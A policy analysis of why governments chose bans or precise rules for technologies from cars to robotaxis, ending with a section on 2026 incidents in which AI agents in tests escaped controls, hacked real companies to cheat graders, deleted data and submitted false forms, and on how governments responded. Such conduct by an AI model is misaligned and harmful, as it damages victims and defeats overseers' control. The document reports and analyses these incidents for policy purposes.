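Excluding near misses matters because some of the most worrying recent failures involved no collision. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly caught Waymo cars driving past while children could be getting on or off. Nobody was hurt, so the federal order did not require a report. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school, and the company refused. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

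A recall of this kind is precise and fast. The company changes the faulty software and sends it to every car, usually without taking the fleet off the road. But the first fix may not work. The Austin district reported further violations after Waymo's first update.

California also had to work out how to enforce ordinary traffic law against driverless cars. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice is not a fine, so its effect depends on how the DMV treats a company that receives many of them. In draft regulations in 2025, the DMV proposed penalties milder than suspension, such as limits on the number of cars or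 where they could go.

Most attempts at broader restrictions have concerned jobs and local control as well as safety. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle and studying the effects on workers. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported the proposal. After a Waymo killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco that October, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow the cars. New York State had never legalised commercial service without a driver. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to permit it outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had opposed it.

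A requirement for a person on board looks like a precise staffing rule, but it removes most of the reason to run the vehicle while leaving it legal, as the crew rule in Britain's Act of 1865 did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have imposed this requirement on heavy driverless trucks in California.

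## What separated the rules from the bans

Across eighteen decisions, the response was only loosely related to the event that preceded it. California stopped one robotaxi company after its car dragged a pedestrian. Paris ended scooter rentals for every company, and India grounded private drones without citing any accident.

| Case | Trigger incident | Harm by then | Users at the time | Who decided | Measure | Duration |
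|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Graubünden, 1900 | Complaints about speed, noise and smell | Some bolting horses and oxen | Few, mostly visitors | Government, then voters | Sweeping ban | 25 years, with a break in 1923–24 |
| Cars, Britain, 1903 | No single event | Danger and nuisance on the roads | Few, mostly rich | Parliament | Speed limit, number plates, licences | 20 mph limit until 1930 |
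| Cars, Prince Edward Island, 1908 | Frightened horses | Fear and lost trade | 7 private cars | Legislature | Sweeping ban | 5 years in full; ended in 1919 |
| Cars, Cincinnati, 1923 | Road deaths | 103 deaths that year | Many | Voters | None; they rejected speed governors | – |
| Drones, India, 2014 | None cited | None cited | Hobbyists and photographers | Aviation regulator, by notice | Ban with no end date | 4 years |
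| Drones, United States, 2015 | Pilots' sightings, White House crash | Firefighting aircraft turned back | Nearly 800,000 sales expected at Christmas | Aviation regulator, later Congress | Registration | Since 2015, with a 7-month gap for hobbyists |
| Drones, Britain, 2019 | Gatwick shutdown | 140,000 passengers disrupted | Hobbyists and businesses | Ministers | Wider no-fly zones | Since March 2019 |
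| Foreign drones, United States, 2025 | Security review | None cited | Most owners of consumer drones | Communications regulator | Ban on new models, with exemptions | Since December 2025 |
| Scooters, San Francisco, 2018 | Unpermitted launch | Thousands of complaints | Customers of three companies | City legislature | Permits | Since 2018 |
| Scooters, Singapore, 2019 | Death of a cyclist | About 90 accidents in 2019 | 7,000 delivery riders and others | Transport authority | Footpath ban | Since November 2019 |
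| Scooters, Paris, 2023 | Years of complaints | 3 deaths in 2022, private scooters included | 16 million trips a year | Advisory vote, then the mayor | Rental ban | Since September 2023 |
| Hoverboards, United States, 2016 | Fires | 52 fires, 2 homes destroyed | At least 500,000 boards | Product safety regulator | Product standard | Since 2016 |
| E-scooters, London transport, 2021 | Fires in a station and on a train | One case of smoke inhalation | Few lawful riders | Transport operator | Ban on its network | Since December 2021 |
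| E-bikes, New York, 2023 | Fires in homes | 6 deaths in 2022 | 65,000 delivery workers and others | City council | Product standard | Since September 2023 |
| Crypto, Japan, 2016 | Failure of Mt. Gox | Coins worth $480 million missing | Customers of a dominant exchange | Parliament | Licensing regime | Since April 2017 |
| Crypto, China, 2017 | Run of coin offerings | Suspected fraud | 105,000 investors in the offerings | Central bank and six agencies | Closure of exchanges | Since September 2017 |
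| Crypto, India, 2018 | None cited | None found at banks | 1.7 million at three exchanges | Central bank | Exchanges cut off from banks | 23 months |
| Driverless cars, California, 2023 | Cruise crash | One pedestrian injured | One company's fleet of 950 | Licensing department | Single-company suspension | Over a year, until GM gave up |

### Worse harm did not bring broader bans

The table offers little evidence that governments ban what hurts people most. Cincinnati had by far the most deaths, yet its voters rejected even a device that would have capped a car's speed. Prince Edward Island banned seven cars that had mainly frightened horses.

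Even for the same technology, the amount of harm doesn't explain why some places wrote rules and others imposed bans. Battery fires killed six New Yorkers in 2022, and the city responded by regulating what shops could sell. London's transport operator banned e-scooters after two fires and one case of smoke inhalation. Japan kept its cryptocurrency exchanges open after customers lost large sums, while China closed its exchanges because of coin offerings that the exchanges had not necessarily run.

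One reason is that total harm grows with use. A product that injures many people usually has many owners who will defend it. Harm per trip or per machine would be a fairer measure, and Prince Edward Island's seven cars might look quite bad by it, but nobody has those figures for most of these cases.

Officials also act on harm they expect. India's aviation regulator worried about security, and London's transport operator worried about a fire in a tunnel. Expected harm fits these bans better than past harm does, but it doesn't fit the response at Gatwick, where ministers had good reason to fear a collision with an airliner and only widened the no-fly zones.

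Harm seems to affect when a government acts more than how broadly it acts. Singapore first cut the speed limit on footpaths, then closed them to scooters after a cyclist died. New York's council voted against fast e-bikes after a crash killed two people.

### Eight conditions in five pairs of places

For five of the six technologies, one place chose a ban and another chose rules. The pairs, with the ban first, are Graubünden and Britain for cars, India and the United States for drones, Paris and San Francisco for scooters, London's transport network and New York City for batteries, and China and Japan for crypto. Driverless cars have no such pair, because California's suspension let Waymo keep operating.

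Each condition below should favour a precise rule over a ban. "Yes" means the place with rules met the condition better than the place with the ban, "no" means the two hardly differed, and "opposite" means the place with the ban met it better. The conditions are listed from most to least supported.

| Condition that should favour a rule | Cars | Drones | Scooters | Batteries | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
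| A legislature decided, or officials consulted widely | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule can name the cause, and officials can check it | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Many users or well-organised makers | Yes | Yes | Opposite | Yes | Opposite |
| Milder rules had not visibly failed | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| A competent regulator already had authority | No | Partly | No | Yes | Opposite |
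| The people harmed also used the technology | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Officials could identify operators | No | No | No | No | No |
| No company had hidden facts | No | No | No | No | Opposite |

Elected legislatures wrote the British, San Franciscan, New York and Japanese rules, while the bans came from a cantonal government and later referendums, a one-page Indian notice, a poll in Paris, a transport operator and a group of Chinese agencies. A yes-or-no ballot leaves no room for detail, and an official who issues a notice needs few people's consent. But the kind of restriction wanted may instead determine who decides. A ban fits on one page, so officials who already want one can use a notice, while a licensing scheme usually needs a statute and staff.

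There are also clear counterexamples. Prince Edward Island's legislature banned cars unanimously, Cincinnati's voters turned down a precise rule, and the American hoverboard standard got its force from an official's letter. But consultation helped stop the New York housing authority's e-bike ban. Court review ended one of India's two bans, the central bank's order on crypto, but it doesn't reliably favour narrow measures. American judges struck down one such measure, drone registration, because the agency lacked the power to require it.

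**One difference was whether a rule could name the cause of the failure.** The hoverboard standard dealt with the board's whole electrical system, and Cruise's recall with one piece of software. Japan capped the share of coins that an exchange may keep online. In Graubünden, by contrast, villagers complained about dust as well as danger, and a speed limit would not have provided the money to asphalt the roads. Someone also has to be able to check the cause. New York could rely on laboratories, but London's station staff had no way to check a battery.

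Paris is a counterexample because city officials knew exactly what annoyed people about scooters, and the companies could use satellite positioning to slow the scooters down. China is another because its officials could have banned initial coin offerings and left ordinary trading alone.

**Users and makers.** New York's delivery workers had their livelihoods at stake and said so. Few people in London could lawfully ride a private e-scooter anywhere, so few lost much when London banned them from its trains. But the amount of use alone is a poor predictor of the outcome. Paris had 16 million scooter trips a year and China had once accounted for most of the world's bitcoin trading, yet both imposed bans.

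Users seem to influence the outcome when officials or courts have to listen to them. Many scooter riders in Paris were tourists who couldn't vote, and few residents voted to keep the service. India's crypto exchanges got a hearing in the Supreme Court, while China's supreme court signed the 2021 notice against crypto. The law can also affect the number of users, as in Graubünden, where cars multiplied only after the ban ended.

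Paris and Singapore both tried narrower rules before their bans, and the failure of those rules gave officials an easy argument for going further. In Japan, thieves robbed exchanges after registration began, but parliament responded with tighter rules on storage. This may be partly because the biggest theft had exposed a particular gap, whereas complaints about scooters on pavements kept coming from all over Paris and Singapore. Graubünden and India banned first and tried rules later.

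Having a rule already drafted seems to matter more than having a regulator with authority. California's licensing department could stop Cruise within weeks because it had issued the permits, but authority also makes a ban quicker, as China's central bank showed. Britain had put plates on heavy road engines before it put them on cars, and New York could adopt battery standards that had already been tested. America's 2025 measure against foreign drones is a counterexample, since the country already had detailed rules for flying and officials barred new foreign models anyway.

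The pairs are little help in testing whether it mattered that the people harmed were users, because a technology tends to hurt the same kinds of people everywhere. Changes over time are more useful. For example, Graubünden's villagers became less hostile to motor vehicles once they could ride the post bus. Across technologies, officials tended to protect customers who lost coins or owned faulty hoverboards, and to remove scooters that annoyed pedestrians. American cars are a large exception, because motorists gained priority on the streets even though most of the dead were pedestrians.

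**Identifiable operators.** Identification matters most when officials are choosing between acting against one company and acting against a whole industry. Arizona could suspend Uber, and California could suspend Cruise, because nobody doubted whose car it was. The scooter companies in Paris were also easy to identify, but this didn't save them, and it made the ban easier to enforce. At Gatwick the police never found an operator, and Britain still chose narrow rules. Rules often create identification where there was none, as number plates and the drone register did.

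**Hidden facts.** Cruise's incomplete account was one of the legal grounds for its suspension, so concealment helped to keep the response narrow. In Japan, the head of Mt. Gox falsified records, and parliament wrote rules for every exchange. Successful concealment can also prevent regulation for years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies drowned out independent research on cigarettes at critical moments, while weaker federal rules overrode state efforts. This condition has the least support because the cases are few and point in different directions.

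### Lawn darts: a ban after eighteen years of milder rules

Two older American bans were not used to build the list, so they can serve as a test. The first covered a garden game in which players threw weighted darts, about a foot long, so that the metal tip stuck in the ground. The CPSC, the agency that later dealt with hoverboards, found that Americans bought 1 to 1.5 million of these darts a year (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Hospital emergency rooms treated about 670 injuries from them a year. More than three-quarters of the victims were under 15, and at least three children had died since 1970.

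The Food and Drug Administration proposed a complete ban on lawn darts in 1970, but after a petition it settled for requiring sellers to market the darts to adults, put warnings on them and keep them out of toy departments. David Snow began campaigning for a full ban after a dart killed his daughter. The Hustle's *Why it’s (thankfully) hard to buy lawn darts* reports that many manufacturers had left off the warning, and that a third of the retailers surveyed stocked the darts beside children's games.

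Better enforcement might not have been enough. In statements the CPSC (1988) published with its vote of 25 May, its chairman, Terrence Scanlon, acknowledged that the most recent death had not involved a breach of the rules. Parents could buy darts labelled for adults and keep them where children played. The tips did not look sharp, so even a careful parent could miss the danger.

Commissioner Anne Graham had moved for a ban in March but did not get the second vote she needed. By May Scanlon supported her, and the motion passed 2 to 1. Carol Dawson, who voted against, said she would not buy or sell the darts herself but was "not prepared to make that absolute choice for every other American". She thought the agency had not exhausted its milder remedies, and it had only just begun taking retailers to court.

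Congress passed its own ban on 21 October. The commission then took its final vote, 2 to 0 with Dawson abstaining, in the same week that a dart severely injured a child in Tennessee (CPSC, 1988). The ban took effect on 19 December.

The CPSC had considered a product standard and found it unworkable. A dart's weight, narrow shaft and speed, together with the thickness of a child's skull, determined whether it went through the bone. Removing the tip that stuck in the ground would have made the dart safer but turned it into a different toy.

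The agency later decided differently on dive sticks, which children fetch from the bottom of a swimming pool and which can impale a child who lands on one. The CPSC's *Dive sticks* explains that only rigid sticks had caused such injuries, so the agency exempted from its ban those that gave way under less than five pounds of force in a set test. The agency could write a precise rule when a test separated the dangerous products from the safe ones.

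The factors listed explain the ban on lawn darts rather poorly. An established regulator with clear authority went through a three-stage process with public comment. The product sold in large numbers, the makers and shops were easy to identify, and many of the injured were playing the game themselves. All of this should have favoured a rule, and only the failure of milder rules clearly pointed to a ban.

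The dangerous part of a lawn dart was easy to name and see, so the condition about causes also wrongly predicts a precise rule, unless it requires that the product can work without the dangerous part. A hoverboard, for example, still works with a safer battery. This requirement makes sense, but it was added after seeing that lawn darts were banned, so they can't count as evidence for it.

How much buyers needed a product also mattered more than how many buyers it had. Nobody relied on lawn darts for work, and the CPSC noted that people could get the same enjoyment from other games.

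### Supersonic flight: a speed limit for a noise problem

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. In 1964 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, tested public tolerance of the booms by having military jets fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed, without asking the city council for permission. Near the end of the tests, 27% of the people polled said they could not live with the booms, according to the FAA's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years*. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* reports that 9,594 people complained of damage to buildings and that the agency paid 229 of them a total of about $12,845.

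The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. Civil aircraft could no longer exceed Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States or its territorial waters without special authorisation. The Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) gives 27 April as the date the ban took effect. No airline was yet flying passengers at such speeds.

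By the tests of breadth and careful use, the Mach 1 limit was a sweeping ban on supersonic travel over land, even though it set an exact speed and left slower flight lawful. It forbade the main use of a supersonic airliner across the whole country, and it applied even to a pilot whose sonic boom never reached the ground.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted the FAA to regulate the boom itself. The agency refused and gave its reasons in the Federal Register. Nobody yet knew how much overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure that a boom causes, the public would accept, and there was no evidence that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. Crews also had no instrument for measuring how loud their boom was on the ground, whereas a Machmeter on the flight deck showed immediately whether they were breaking a speed limit.

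Others wanted the FAA to end all supersonic testing. The agency refused that too, writing that abandoning a new technology was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth". Companies could still apply to fly in designated test areas, but they had to show that their aircraft were acceptable, since the FAA did not think the public should bear the risk. One commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft if it might be illegal to fly. The agency replied that manufacturers would have to weigh that risk against the possible market.

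It also promised to review any restriction that proved unnecessary, which took more than half a century. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace it with a limit on overpressure at the surface:

overpressure ≤ 0.11 pounds per square foot

Aircraft can meet this limit through Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so shock waves from a high aircraft bend upwards as they descend. At the right height, speed and weather, they turn back before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. In NASA tests, the noise left at the surface was a low rumble about as loud as street noise. An operator would have to show the FAA by measurement, modelling or another method that its flights would stay below the limit.

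The agency published the proposal on 2 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject in March, but the Senate had not yet acted. Comments closed on 17 August, and the ban still applied later that month (DLA Piper, 2026). The agency had not issued a final rule by early December. A final rule would not be enough to start passenger flights, because the proposal covers only noise in cruise. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency planned a separate proposal on take-off and landing noise and aimed to finish both rules by mid-2027.

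The list explains this case better. In 1973 officials could name the cause but had no way to set a limit or let crews check it, so they regulated speed instead. The technology had no passengers to defend it, and the people under the flight path heard the noise without making the journey. All of this favoured a ban. Other factors should have favoured a narrower rule: the agency had authority and consulted the public at length, the airlines and manufacturers would have been easy to identify, and no milder rule had failed.

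The 2026 proposal adds some support for the condition about causes, since the FAA moved towards a noise limit once engineers could measure and predict the boom. But better measurement can't explain the timing by itself, because the FAA was acting under a presidential order intended partly to help American companies lead the industry.

After these two cases, the ranking looks like this:

1. The rule can name a cause that officials can check and the product can do without.
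2. Many people depend on the technology and can get a hearing.
3. A legislature decides, or officials consult widely.
4. Milder rules have not visibly failed.
5. The people harmed also use the technology.
6. A competent regulator already has authority.
7. Officials can identify the operators.
8. No company has hidden facts.

Who made the decision no longer ranks first among the conditions, because both test cases went through slow, public procedures and still ended in bans. Regulatory authority also ranks lower, for much the same reason. The last two conditions still help answer a different question, whether officials will stop one company or all of them.

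### What a comparison this small can show

Eight explanations are a lot for five pairs. Suppose that none of the conditions had any influence, and that each pointed in the expected direction half the time by luck. The chance that a given condition fitted all five pairs would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the eight did so would be

1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 0.22

or more than one in five, if the conditions were independent. The good score for who decided could therefore easily be an accident. The conditions also overlap, because a technology with many users is more likely to have organised makers, a regulator and a standard on the shelf.

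The cases are also famous. People remember Graubünden for its extreme ban and Paris for a vote that made news around the world. Thousands of other towns had a few accidents with cars or scooters, and no one wrote about how they responded. Like the disasters in *Policy Shock*, these cases can suggest why one place chose a ban and another a rule, but not how often either happens.

Hindsight is harder to remove. A limit on cryptocurrency kept online seems an obvious precise rule now because Japan wrote one after a theft. Before that, an official might have said that hacking had no single cause. Some classifications are also a matter of judgment, and another reader could reasonably call Singapore's footpath rule precise.

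Bommasani and colleagues, who used historical cases to advise California on AI, tried to reduce these problems by concentrating on moments when regulation could have changed the result and by reading newspapers, articles and government documents from the time. Those documents help because they show what officials knew before the outcome was clear. The choice of moments is less of a safeguard, since a researcher must already know the history to decide which moments mattered. They also caution that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel.

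The places also influenced one another. Melbourne and Madrid ended scooter rentals after Paris did, and Japan's exchange law followed international guidance that other countries also received. Counting such decisions as independent would overstate the evidence. A fairer test would include every place in a group that encountered a technology at about the same time, such as all the Swiss cantons in 1900, and record the eight conditions for each before looking up its decision.

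## AI agents: the incidents of 2026 and the first government responses

AI agents come closer to providing such a test, because several governments learned of the same series of incidents within a few months of each other in 2026, and most are still deciding what to do. The agents were mostly models that companies were still training or testing, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They got into other people's computers, read or copied private data, and sent false information to public bodies, but nobody has reported a death or an injury.

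### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion entirely to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

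OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in unusual detail a test of how well several models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents got around the controls, exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not given them, and searched outside systems for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

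Most of this was an attempt to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they had read that the grader also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the intrusion continued.

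OpenAI missed some early signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the weaknesses they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents reached Hugging Face within days. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring exposed the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

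On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target computer and a secret to find on it. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April.

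The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

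Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an organisation's system. According to SecurityWeek, it changed account settings, read one person's private information and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. Anthropic found the incident in August while collecting records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

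The company also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

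The two explanations suggest different rules. If the faulty connection was to blame, a government could require companies to isolate test computers from the internet, which Anthropic still believes would have prevented all four incidents. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but it is much harder to check how a model will behave if it does reach the internet. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

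Other companies and outside testers reported similar incidents. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also describes an OpenAI model that broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, much as Claude had. Meta disclosed its own incident in early August. On 18 September Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

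The immediate cause of several of these cases was a test that the company wrongly believed was closed. This makes the first half of a precise rule easy to write. It also means the incidents provide little evidence about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to attack anything and more safeguards are switched on.

### The Medicare portal and the false forms

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data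 and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or anyone's personal information.

OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review of billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

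Two of Anthropic's incidents involved no break-in. In one of them, on 18 July, the company was having Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

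Another Anthropic model submitted 20 American visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The forms were open to anyone, so a rule against unauthorised access might not cover either case. The harm was that a machine gave a public body false information, and the body had no way of knowing.

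### How long the news took

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the victim learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | Found it itself; OpenAI came forward by 21 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | By 30 July | No date given | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | No date given | September |
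| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September | September |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Google is harder to place in the table. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the three companies, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

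A reporting deadline would shorten only some of these delays, because they have different causes. In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the break-in, and another 29 before it told anybody in Australia. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three and left the 54 unchanged. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip, then roughly two weeks at most to tell the police. Companies can report only the incidents they have found, and these companies were finding them by searching old records.

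OpenAI was much quicker to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion, going public a day after it connected its agents to it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so other people were looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia knew there was anything to look for. Two cases aren't enough to establish that publicity made the difference. OpenAI says it took longer in the Australian case because it was waiting to complete its internal investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response.

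The incidents were therefore easy to trace only after a company had come forward. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI had to establish whose they were. The police in Philadelphia had only a spam message, and the State Department had only 20 unremarkable applications. A crashed robotaxi, by contrast, has its owner's name on the door, so officials would have known to ask Cruise even if the company had told them nothing.

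### The broadest measures

The earliest restriction on agents came before any of these disclosures. In March 2026 Chinese authorities sent out notices against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on users' own computers, in state bodies and banks. The notices were sweeping inside those institutions because they applied however carefully an employee used the agent, but they did not forbid agents in general or apply to the public. The nearest parallel among the older cases is London's ban on e-bikes on its trains, which also came from a body deciding what to allow on its own premises. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts has as much reason to worry about a small chance of failure as a train operator has to worry about a small chance of fire in a tunnel.

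The most sweeping proposal has come from campaigners rather than a government. On 12 November, several nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from further developing the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity.

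If the groups won everything they asked for, all five companies would face something like a moratorium on new models, however carefully each one ran its tests. The ruling alone would not take existing models away from their users. Unlike the exchanges in India, which went to court to remove a regulator's ban, the plaintiffs here are asking a court to impose a ban that no regulator or legislature has adopted, which is an ambitious use of a law on business practices.

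The industry's leaders have also talked about slowing down, which no scooter company or crypto exchange did in the earlier cases. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to bring the leading companies together to discuss it. None of this has produced a binding limit, and the firms that called for a slower pace have kept releasing products.

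### The order against Anthropic in June

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. This looks like a single-company suspension, like the one California imposed on Cruise, and could be read as the first penalty for a rogue agent.

The export-control order does not belong among the responses to the agent incidents. It came almost five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion and seven weeks before Anthropic told the public about its own incidents. Export controls are also designed to restrict who may receive a technology, not to correct how it behaves in a test. The order did show, however, that the government could take a leading model off the market in a day.

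An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models. But companies had good reason to cooperate, because the export-control order showed what could happen and OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

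A licensing regime normally has published conditions, as San Francisco's scooter permits did. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. One of the tests for separating a rule from a ban was whether being careful is enough for approval, and applicants can't tell if they don't know the conditions. In the Senate, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory.

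### An accord, then a demand

President Trump's main response to the incidents was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

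1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes what the others find.

The accord's first layer directly addresses the Hugging Face and Claude incidents, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for turning its measures into law later. Basu says it makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

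Anthropic reported the visa applications nine days after the accord, and the administration's tone changed. On 9 October, the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump had set up to handle AI, issued a statement about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. They told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional".

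The statement was incomplete as an incident reporting duty. It told companies to report "immediately" but did not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues point out that it didn't make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. No new law backed it. A company that wanted to comply would have to guess whether to report every odd action by every model or only those that someone objected to, and a company that didn't want to comply could choose the narrower reading.

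The officials may yet fill in the details. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

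### Why the state laws did not apply

No federal law clearly requires an American company to report that one of its agents has broken into somebody's computer. Three states have passed reporting laws. The table lists them with the other duties and demands and the federal order on automated car crashes.

| Rule | What companies have to report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
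| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| White House statement | "Incidents", not defined | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| Federal order on automated cars | Crashes that involve, for example, an airbag, a tow truck or an injured pedestrian | 5 days | In force |

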